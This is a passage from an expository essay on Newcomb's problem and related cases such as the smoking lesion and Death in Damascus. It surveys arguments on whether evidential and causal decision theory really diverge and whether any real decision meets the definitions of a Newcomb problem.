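Khan shows that the method is less successful in Death in Damascus. In Khan's version, survival is worth 10 and fleeing to Aleppo costs 1. Let *a* be the probability that Death is in Aleppo given that the agent stays, and *b* the same probability given that the agent flees. The EDT values are:

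- Staying: 10a
- Fleeing: 9 − 10b

These are equal when a + b = 0.9. If *a* and *b* move toward each other in equal steps during deliberation, as Khan considers plausible, their sum stays constant, so the outcome depends on where they start. If the predictor is equally accurate for both cities, the sum is 1 and the agent becomes certain of staying. A causal decision theorist who deliberates in Joyce's way ends up undecided, with a probability of fleeing slightly below one half. The two theories agree only if one adjusts the path and speed of deliberation to make them agree.

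Newcomb's problem avoids this difficulty because its two acts are equally good when the difference between the conditional probabilities equals r, the ratio of the small prize to the large one. Deliberation in Huttegger's model shrinks that difference, so it must eventually fall below r. In the test-case version of Death in Damascus, where fleeing carries no penalty, the acts are equally good when the conditional probabilities sum to 1. If the predictor is equally accurate for both cities, the sum starts at 1 and stays there, so deliberation gives the agent no reason to prefer either city.

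### Predictors that follow the choice to the end

A metatickle works only if the agent can observe what the predictor relies on. Suppose the predictor looks only at the agent's first inclination. An agent that notices it is inclined to take one box can infer that the opaque box is probably full, and it learns nothing more about the contents from whether it follows that inclination. Under EDT, it should then take both boxes.

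But Stern, in *The Chances of Choices*, points out that the predictor may also take account of whether the agent follows through. If the predictor is 90% accurate about the final choice, whatever the initial inclination, then

P(full | one-boxing, inclined to one-box) = 0.9

P(full | two-boxing, inclined to one-box) = 0.1

The agent's knowledge of its inclination makes no difference. Ahmed's redescription of the options as attempts does not help either, because this predictor forecasts what the agent will try to do.

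Neal's definition of a Newcomb problem requires that nothing the participant knows should affect the predictor's accuracy. This covers private facts, such as having hated a decision theory course, and facts about the deliberation itself, such as a first inclination or an argument the participant has just remembered. If the tickle defence works for a participant, then that person is not facing a Newcomb problem in Neal's sense.

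Huttegger accepts that deliberation may fail to remove the correlation if the agent believes the predictor knows more than the agent does about how the agent chooses. Such an agent does not act with "integrity", Huttegger's term for choosing purely on the basis of one's beliefs, desires and a decision rule one endorses. Huttegger compares this with the philosopher Frank Ramsey's thesis that, for the person choosing, present choices are irrelevant to any past event. On Ramsey's view the correlation never exists for that person, while Huttegger claims only that it vanishes for agents with integrity.

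An accurate predictor may not need to exploit hidden influences. By simulating the whole deliberation, it can foresee the choice of an agent that acts purely on its own reasons. Halfway through deliberating, the agent may know all its current beliefs and desires but won't know what it will choose until it decides, while the simulation has already finished. The same timing problem arose for the smoker, and EDT's defenders have to choose whether deliberation stops while the act is still evidence or continues until there is nothing left to decide.

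The smoking lesion case differs from Newcomb's problem because the lesion does not affect the later stages of deliberation. Once a person has noticed a craving, how they respond to it gives no further evidence about the lesion. Talbott's distinction between interfering and genuinely predicting separates the two cases in roughly the same way.

### Frequencies among other people

Whether a correlation applies to someone also depends on the group in which it was found, which statisticians call the reference class. Suppose the 1,000 people in the illustration had never heard of the lesion and smoked or abstained as they liked. Someone who reads about them and abstains because of the correlation belongs to a new group. If 95% of readers with the lesion and 95% of those without it abstain for this reason, then 20% of the abstaining readers and 20% of the smoking readers have the lesion. Among these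 readers, abstaining is therefore no longer evidence that someone lacks the lesion.

The predictor's record in Newcomb's problem comes from people who faced the same choice as the agent. Nozick (1969) specifies that the predictor has often correctly predicted other people's choices in this situation, and that many of these people are similar to the agent. Neal adds that the participants must include some people inclined to think carefully. So the record includes people who knew about the correlation, thought it irrelevant and took both boxes, as the predictor had foreseen.

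*Newcomb University* (Elga 2019) is a short play about Professor Causey, who works in a building with peculiar electrical outlets. Each outlet scans the brain of anyone who approaches. If it predicts a touch, it gives a shock to a person who touches it and a worse shock to one who does not. If it predicts no touch, it plays a pleasant melody when touched and otherwise does nothing. Touching is better in either case, so Causey touches every outlet and gets a shock every time, while students who have not taken the advanced course on causal decision theory walk past unharmed. Causey knows exactly how the outlets work, but this knowledge does not weaken the correlation between touching an outlet and getting a shock.

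The agent may still have reason to use a narrower reference class. If the predictor were right about 90% of all participants but did no better than chance with philosophers, a philosopher should go by the rate for philosophers. *Realistic Newcomb Problems (EDC, ch.4)* describes a case with nearly the narrowest class possible. The agent has swallowed a pill that blocks new memories for a few minutes, and is told that it faced the same choice yesterday, with the same information and after taking the same pill. The opaque box holds $1,000 if the agent took one box yesterday and nothing if it took two. The transparent box holds $10, and all winnings go to the agent's favourite charity. The agent need not worry that the record comes from people who reason differently, because it comes from the agent's own reasoning a day earlier.

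### Choices as interventions

Philosophers have also tried to remove the correlation by redescribing the act. In *Conditioning and Intervening* (1994), Glymour and Meek traced much of the dispute over Newcomb-like problems to the difference between conditioning on an event and conditioning on an intervention that brings it about. An intervention is roughly an action that none of the other factors under consideration causes.

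In the lesion example, conditioning on smoking raises the probability of the lesion from 20% to 42%. Conditioning on an intervention to smoke leaves it at 20%, even for people who know nothing about their urges. For someone who knows they have the urge, the probability starts at 69% and stays there.

On this view, both sides can use the EDT formula. People who regard the choice as an intervention will take both boxes, and people who regard it as foreseeable by the predictor will take one. In *Decision and Intervention*, Stern quotes Glymour and Meek's conclusion that the two sides differ over "the causal processes at work" and not over the norms of rational choice.

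The predictor has foreseen nearly everyone's choice, so an agent has no reason to think its own is an exception. Stern concedes this difficulty, but suggests that a defender of two-boxing can say that the standards of rationality apply only to genuine choices, and that only interventions count as genuine choices. On this view, the agent should choose as if it were intervening, even if it is almost certain that it is not. In a 2018 essay, Stern argued along these lines that the dispute over Newcomb's problem is really about the nature of choice.

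Gallow replies that predictability matters to EDT but not to CDT. Causal decision theorists recommend two-boxing whether or not the predictor can foresee the choice, so their disagreement with EDT cannot be about predictability. A calculation supports this reply. Suppose an agent facing the 90% predictor gives probability *u* to its choice being unforeseeable, whichever act it chooses. Then δ is 0.8 × (1 − *u*), and EDT recommends one-boxing unless *u* is above 99.875%, while CDT recommends two-boxing at every value of *u*. EDT therefore agrees with CDT only if the agent is almost certain that its choice is unforeseeable.

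Schwarz, in *Interventionist decision theory without interventions*, argues that there may be no suitable intervention to condition on. If prior causes fully determine the agent's choice, and the predictor errs only because it sees those causes imperfectly, then nothing affects the choice independently of those causes, although the agent still has to decide, as a robot would. In other cases, events the agent does not control meet the technical definition of an intervention, such as random electromagnetic fluctuations in its muscles that sometimes make it take one box. In a later post, Schwarz adds that an agent in Newcomb's problem should be confident that the predictor has foreseen whatever the agent decides, so the decision can hardly be an intervention.

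Even a true intervention can be evidence about things it does not affect. Stern explains this in *Correlation, Causation, and Choice* with two weather forecasters, Jim and Kim. Jim puts the chance of rain in New Orleans and the chance of bad air in Shanghai at 0.8 each, Kim puts both at 0.4, and one of them is right about both. There is no causal connection between the two cities' weather. But if the forecasters are initially equally credible, seeing rain in New Orleans makes Jim twice as credible as Kim and raises the probability of bad air in Shanghai from 0.6 to 0.67. An intervention can be evidence in the same way when the agent is unsure of the chances of its own interventions.

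Another difficulty arises when the agent already knows about an effect of its choice. In Stern's example, a pregnant woman learns from an oracle that her baby will be underweight. Underweight babies do better if the cause is smoking than if it is a genetic condition. Because smoking would explain the low weight, taking it up would be evidence against the genetic condition, even as an intervention, but it would not prevent the condition.

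Stern responds by restricting what counts as a genuine choice. Under "chance transparency", the agent must be certain of its chance of choosing each option, which deals with the forecasters. Under the stronger "chance indifference", every option must have the same chance, which also provides a rationale for handling the oracle. But a predictor that is right 90% of the time by studying people's dispositions depends on those dispositions making one option more likely than the other. Under chance indifference, the people who are easiest to predict were not making genuine choices. Stern accepts that some readers will find such constraints too demanding, and says that this could be the start of an argument against two-boxing.

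If, as this view holds, the agent's options are interventions that give no evidence about the prediction, then P(K | a) equals P(K) for every option, and Newcomb's problem itself oddly fails the evidential test for being Newcomb-like. Whether it is Newcomb-like then depends on a theory of what choosing is, which the description of the boxes does not include.

### One round or many

The predictor must have played before to have a track record, which can justify the conditional probabilities. The agent does not need to play again, and future rounds can give the current choice effects that it would not otherwise have. Neal therefore requires that participants care only about the money from a single episode, and thinks this probably means that nobody can take part twice.

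Suppose that a predictor fills the opaque box whenever the agent took one box in the previous round. One-boxing today costs $1,000 and, if there is another round, puts $1 million in the next box. If the probability of another round is *w*, CDT recommends one-boxing as long as

w × $1,000,000 > $1,000

that is, whenever *w* is above 0.1%. The prediction for today's box is still causally independent of today's choice, but the prediction for tomorrow's is not. One-boxing has become an investment, and EDT and CDT can agree on it.

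*Newcomb's Problem and Repeated Prisoners’ Dilemmas* explains why both answers seem attractive by distinguishing single from repeated games. Schmidt-Petri treats Newcomb's problem as a prisoner's dilemma, where two-boxing is the answer to the single game and one-boxing is the answer to the indefinitely repeated game, and thinks Nozick's description could fit either.

The first half of this is what CDT recommends, so it will not persuade an evidential decision theorist. The second half holds only if later predictions respond to earlier acts. A predictor could instead scan the agent once and fill the boxes for every future round before the first begins. Even if the game goes on indefinitely, two-boxing then adds $1,000 in each round and never changes a later box, so EDT and CDT still disagree. The game also does not have to be indefinite. With the predictor that copies the agent's previous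 choice, two rounds are enough to make one-boxing the better act in the first, even if everyone knows that the second is the final round.

In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, cooperation is worthwhile because the other player may retaliate against a confession. This result carries over to Newcomb's problem only if the predictor follows a similar policy. Indefinite repetition alone does not guarantee cooperation, since the best reply to a partner who confesses in every round, whatever happens, is always to confess.

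Nozick's text gives limited support to the claim that his description is ambiguous. He writes that the being has often predicted the agent's own choices, and that it has predicted other people's choices in this situation. This makes the next prediction credible without implying that the agent will face the boxes again. But the passage does not exclude further rounds, so a reader could still imagine them, and some of the appeal of one-boxing may come from imagining them.

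Schmidt-Petri also argues that the predictor's success needs no supernatural explanation, because two players who both maximise their payoffs in a symmetrical game will act alike. This explains why their acts match, but Sobel's prisoner example shows that a likely match does not make one act evidence of the other.

Abstaining repeatedly does not remove the smoking lesion, so repetition cannot make abstaining an investment in the same way. By contrast, the habits people form may affect what a brain-scanning outlet predicts. Elga notes that causal decision theorists can agree that someone who expects to pass many such outlets should try to become a person who does not touch them. Becoming such a person would change the results of later scans. By CDT's standards, it would not make refraining the better act at an outlet that has already made its prediction.

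The memory pill case falls between the single and the repeated case. If the agent is sure that today is the second day, its choice has no effect on the contents of any box. But if the organisers run both days with the same script, the agent also hears about a "yesterday" on the first day. Taking one box on that day costs $10 and puts $1,000 in the next day's box. A causal decision theorist who thinks there is more than a 1% chance that today is the first day should therefore take one box.

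## Whether any decision meets the criteria

The memory pill case is an attempt to describe a Newcomb problem that someone could really face. Sceptics doubt that any such attempt can succeed, but their objections differ and threaten different definitions. José Luis Bermúdez argues that an ideal agent never faces a Newcomb problem. Others think the description of the problem is incoherent, so no one could face it. Huw Price and Yang Liu accept the description but argue that one-boxing may count as causing the million.

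### Ideal agents and available information

In a 2018 essay, Bermúdez extends the tickle defence. Newcomb's problem is supposed to be a dilemma for the person deciding, not just for an observer. To see that EDT and CDT give different advice, that person must know their own probabilities and utilities and know that they maximise expected utility. But in realistic cases, the act is linked to the state through those same probabilities and utilities, so anyone who can recognise the conflict already has the information the act would provide. P(K | a) then equals P(K) for every act, and EDT and CDT agree.

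As Gallow points out, this conclusion depends on Bermúdez's definition, and people still face the choices that others offer as examples. One of Gallow's examples is a Calvinist facing temptation. Resisting it is evidence of being predestined for heaven, but nothing the Calvinist does can change whether they are. People who believe this theology have to make the choice even if the theology is false.

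A broader definition does not entirely avoid the problem. If P(K | a) equals P(K), the decision fails the evidential definition as well as the conflict one. The computational and policy definitions are less vulnerable because they do not depend on what the agent knows.

Bermúdez's argument, like the tickle defence, assumes more self-knowledge than EDT or CDT requires, and it is weak when the predictor tracks the final choice.

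Ahmed rejects most of the supposed real-life cases too. According to *Realistic Newcomb Problems (EDC, ch.4)*, Ahmed accepts only prisoner's dilemmas of the kind Lewis described, where neither theory's advice is obviously wrong. Ahmed has also suggested that voting might qualify, citing a 1992 Canadian referendum in which students who planned to vote Yes expected a larger Yes vote than students who planned to vote No. Bermúdez replies that the students may have wanted to join the winning side, in which case their forecasts explain their votes, and they did not treat their own votes as evidence about other people's.

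*Realistic Newcomb Problems (EDC, ch.4)* defends even the original problem as fairly realistic, because it needs only an agent who believes that someone has predicted the choice. In the memory pill case, the organisers could hire actors to create a convincing track record, and the post suggests that many people would then give the story a probability above 0.8. The sure $10 is a hundredth of the $1,000 prize, so EDT recommends one-boxing if δ is above 0.01. If an agent gives the story a probability of 0.8, and thinks the contents are unrelated to the choice if the story is false, δ passes this threshold when the agent expects today's choice to match yesterday's more than about 50.6% of the time.

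Self-knowledge does not obviously remove this link, because an agent may not know what it concluded yesterday until it reaches a conclusion today. Bermúdez's argument therefore succeeds for agents that can always foresee their own choices, but the evidential and conflict definitions can still apply to other agents.

### A regress in the description

Maitzen and Wilson (2003), in *Newcomb's Hidden Regress*, argue that nobody can understand Newcomb's problem, let alone solve it. An agent who does not believe that the contents of the box depend on a prediction should obviously take both boxes. To face the problem, the agent must therefore believe that the predictor has forecast how many boxes it will take. This forecast must concern how many boxes the agent will take when it believes that the predictor has forecast how many boxes it will take, because an agent without that belief would trivially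 take two. But the longer description ends with the same words and needs the same qualification again, so a full description would be infinitely long.

Maitzen and Wilson also object to a version without the predictor, in which the agent is told only that the opaque box is probably full given one-boxing and probably empty given two-boxing. They argue that a rational agent gives one-boxing a probability of zero unless it accepts these conditional probabilities. But the probability of a full box given one-boxing is undefined unless one-boxing already has a probability above zero. Each condition presupposes the other, which they regard as a second regress.

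However, a forecast can identify a choice without fully describing the circumstances. "Which boxes will the person in this room take at noon?" refers to a single event, whatever that person believes. An even clearer case is a program that receives a page of text explaining the problem, when the predictor runs the same program on the same page. The page mentions the predictor but is still only one page long. Bell and colleagues' version needs just one rule for the prediction, that the box is full with probability *p*, the agent's own probability of one-boxing.

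The second regress is not clearly vicious either. It shows that the agent must both accept the conditional probabilities and give one-boxing some chance, but not that it must do one before the other. An agent that has not yet worked out which act is rational can do both at once.

If the first regress were genuine, it would threaten all four definitions, because they would have no intelligible Newcomb's problem to classify. The second threatens only the evidential and conflict definitions, which use probabilities conditional on the act.

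### Too much information

Richard Jeffrey, whose 1965 book gave EDT its standard form, came to think that Newcomb problems are not real decisions. Jeffrey, in *Decision*, objects that they specify too many conditional probabilities. If the story gives the probability of each state given each act, and also the probability of each act given each state, it fixes how likely the agent is to perform each act:

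P(one-boxing) / P(two-boxing) = [P(one-boxing | full) × P(full | two-boxing)] / [P(two-boxing | full) × P(full | one-boxing)]

With the 90% predictor, the box is full with probability 0.9 given that the agent one-boxes and 0.1 given that it two-boxes. Suppose we also stipulate that one-boxers receive 90% of the full boxes. The agent must then consider itself equally likely to choose either act, and it cannot become more confident of one-boxing without contradicting one of these stipulations.

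The test case avoids this objection because it specifies only the predictor's accuracy for each act. The share of full boxes that go to one-boxers can then change while the agent deliberates, as Jeffrey thinks it should in an ordinary decision.

But Jeffrey's account of causal judgement creates another difficulty. He suggests that people treat one thing as promoting another if it raises the other's probability and the two conditional probabilities stay constant while the probability of the supposed cause varies. Suppose the probabilities of a full box given one-boxing and two-boxing stay at 0.9 and 0.1 as the agent leans towards one-boxing. By this test, the agent then treats one-boxing as promoting a full box, although the story says that the choice doesn't affect the contents. If the probabilities change, the predictor's record no longer settles what EDT recommends at the end of deliberation.

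Jeffrey's main example is the hypothesis, which the statistician R. A. Fisher urged people to take seriously in 1959, that a gene inclines people both to smoke and to develop lung cancer. A smoker is deciding whether to continue, and has a 30% chance of carrying the bad form of the gene:

| | Bad form | Good form |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of continuing to smoke | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Probability of cancer | 0.2 | 0.01 |

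The probability of cancer is 9.3% given continuing and 2.5% given quitting, so quitting looks better under EDT. Yet a smoker who knew which form of the gene they had would prefer to continue in either case. The probability of quitting never rises above 0.5, whatever the smoker learns about the gene. Jeffrey concludes that the gene has already committed the smoker to one of two gambles between continuing and quitting, and that neither act is really an option. He concedes that ordinary deliberation may also be a way of discovering an existing commitment.

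Joyce (2006), in *Are Newcomb problems really decisions?*, replies that deliberating agents can create evidence about their own acts. A person's beliefs about an immediately available act are so closely tied to the act's immediate causes that this new evidence can outweigh any earlier correlation. In Jeffrey's example, the smoker starts with a 62% probability of continuing, but a firm decision to quit is strong evidence of quitting.

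This restores the choice but may not preserve the correlation. If a firm decision overrides the gene's usual influence, quitting may not be evidence about the gene. The case would then fail the evidential definition, even though it is a real decision. This problem does not arise with a predictor that also foresees firm decisions.

Jeffrey's view is a problem mainly for the evidential and conflict definitions, which require both a choice that is still open to the agent and probabilities conditional on that choice. It is less of a problem for the policy definition, because an engineer can compare two policies for a machine without asking whether the machine regards its acts as free.

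### Too little information

Other critics think the problem specifies too little. In their 2020 paper *Newcomb's problem isn't a choice dilemma*, Zhanglyu Li and Frank Zenker argue that Newcomb's original wording leaves out the causal information needed to fix the probabilities, and that there is a single rational choice once this information is supplied. ICFO, a research centre in Warsaw, summarises the paper in a notice titled *New publication in Synthese*.

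They build on Wolpert and Benford (2013), in *The lesson of Newcomb's paradox*. An earlier version, *What does Newcomb's paradox teach us?*, compares the reasoning of two imaginary players, Fearful and Realist. Each supposes that the agent controls its probability of one-boxing, *c*, but they disagree about what the predictor controls. Fearful thinks that it is the accuracy for each act, and Realist thinks that it is the probability *g* that the box is full. With a 90% predictor, the two structures are:

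| | Fearful | Realist |
|---|---|---|
| One-boxing, box full | 0.9c | gc |
| One-boxing, box empty | 0.1c | (1 − g)c |
| Two-boxing, box full | 0.1(1 − c) | g(1 − c) |
| Two-boxing, box empty | 0.9(1 − c) | (1 − g)(1 − c) |
| Average payoff | $101,000 + $799,000c | $1,000,000g + $1,000(1 − c) |
| Best policy | One-boxing for certain | Two-boxing for certain |

The agent cannot be in both situations and remain free to choose any *c*. In Fearful's structure, the probability of a full box is 0.1 + 0.8*c*, which varies with *c*, but in Realist's it is fixed. In Realist's structure, the box is equally likely to be full whichever act the agent chooses, so the predictor cannot be 90% accurate about both acts. Wolpert and Benford conclude that the question is not properly posed until the structure is specified. The same incompatibility arises for any predictor better than chance, so they consider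 the predictor's exact accuracy irrelevant.

They also note that the mathematics would be the same if the being made its "prediction" after the choice, for example by observing it. Realist would then have to assume that the agent can hide its choice so well that the being can only guess. This makes Realist's structure hard to reconcile with a predictor that has a good record.

If these were the only two structures, Newcomb's problem would meet none of the four definitions. In Fearful's structure, the contents depend on the agent's policy and decision process only through the act. If this dependence is causal, EDT and CDT both recommend one-boxing. In Realist's structure, the contents do not depend on the agent, and both theories recommend two-boxing.

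A third possibility is that an earlier disposition influences both the act and the prediction. Suppose that half of all agents are disposed to one-box and half to two-box, that everyone acts as disposed, and that the predictor reads dispositions with 90% accuracy. The four combinations of act and prediction then have probabilities of 0.45, 0.05, 0.05 and 0.45, as in Fearful's structure when *c* is 0.5. But an outside intervention on the act would leave the probability of a full box at 0.5, as Realist assumes.

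This description is causally complete, but EDT and CDT still disagree. Adding causal information therefore only specifies what they disagree about, unless it implies that the choice influences the prediction or is independent of it.

The missing-information argument is stronger against the policy definition, because an accuracy figure alone does not show whether the forecast matches the act or responds to the policy.

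### One-boxing as a cause

The remaining objection concerns the condition that the agent's choice has no influence on the box. Price and Liu (2018), in *“Click!” Bait for Causalists*, start from a 1954 example by the philosopher Michael Dummett. Someone finds that an envelope never contains a bill if they say "Click!" before opening it. This continues for months, and they can find no ordinary explanation. Dummett thought it would be rational to keep saying "Click!". Price and Liu add a two-pence charge for saying it, which turns the case into a Newcomb problem. Staying silent saves two pence whatever the envelope contains, but people who pay never seem to get bills.

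Dummett at first called this link "quasi-causation", and by 1964 was willing to call it backward causation. On the later usage, CDT recommends paying, just as EDT does. Price and Liu argue that a causal decision theorist who rejects this usage faces a dilemma about what makes something a cause:

- The test for causation may be independent of rational choice, such as a rule that causes never come after their effects. The theorist must then explain why a rational agent should always respect that rule, even when ignoring it reliably leads to better results.
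- The test may be whether it would be rational to do one thing in order to get the other. CDT then cannot settle whether one-boxing is rational, because nobody can say what one-boxing causes until they have answered that question.

Stipulating that causation works in the usual way does not help, in their view, because it just selects the first option.

They support this with an analogy in which a trustworthy crystal ball shows that a fair coin will land tails. Lewis held that such evidence overrides the usual rule of matching one's confidence to the chances, while the philosopher Ned Hall says that the chances are unusual here. On either view, it would be foolish to bet on heads at even odds. Price and Liu compare two-boxers to someone who accepts the bet because the coin is fair.

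Not every correlation counts as causal on this view. Price and Liu argue that people who give up smoking to avoid the lesion would have it as often as those who continue, so quitting does not help them avoid it. Price (2011), in *Causation, Chance and the Rational Significance of Supernatural Evidence*, likewise sides with one-boxers in the most supernatural versions of Newcomb's problem and with causal decision theorists in more realistic cases.

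Two-boxers can question the test by arguing, as Spencer explains, that one-boxers are richer only because they had better opportunities. Among people whose opaque boxes have the same contents, those who take both boxes always leave with $1,000 more.

Spencer also suggests a way to accept the first option and still explain why causation matters. Suppose that a rational agent maximises its expectation of an option's actual value, meaning what the agent would get by choosing it. The agent can then be certain that two-boxing has the higher actual value, without knowing whether the box is full. Causation matters because it determines what the agent would get, something the agent cares about.

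Price and Liu would dispute that certainty. They think a one-boxer can say "if I had taken both boxes, I would have been poorer", and that the same dilemma arises for any test of whether this is true. Spencer leaves open whether one can defend a causal account of actual value. The suggestion gives causal decision theorists a reason for their rule, but the reason depends on a reading of "would" that their opponents reject.

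If one-boxing causes the million, Newcomb's problem does not meet the evidential definition, the conflict definition or Joyce's conditions. The policy definition still applies because it does not require causal independence. The computational version also still applies, because a predictor that simulates the agent depends on the agent's decision process by a route that does not go through the act.

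These consequences depend on adopting Dummett's later terminology. Price and Liu regard that as a choice about words, and are also willing to reserve "cause" for ordinary, forward-looking influence. If the word is used that way, Newcomb's problem can meet all four definitions, and their remaining claim is that EDT gives the right advice in it.
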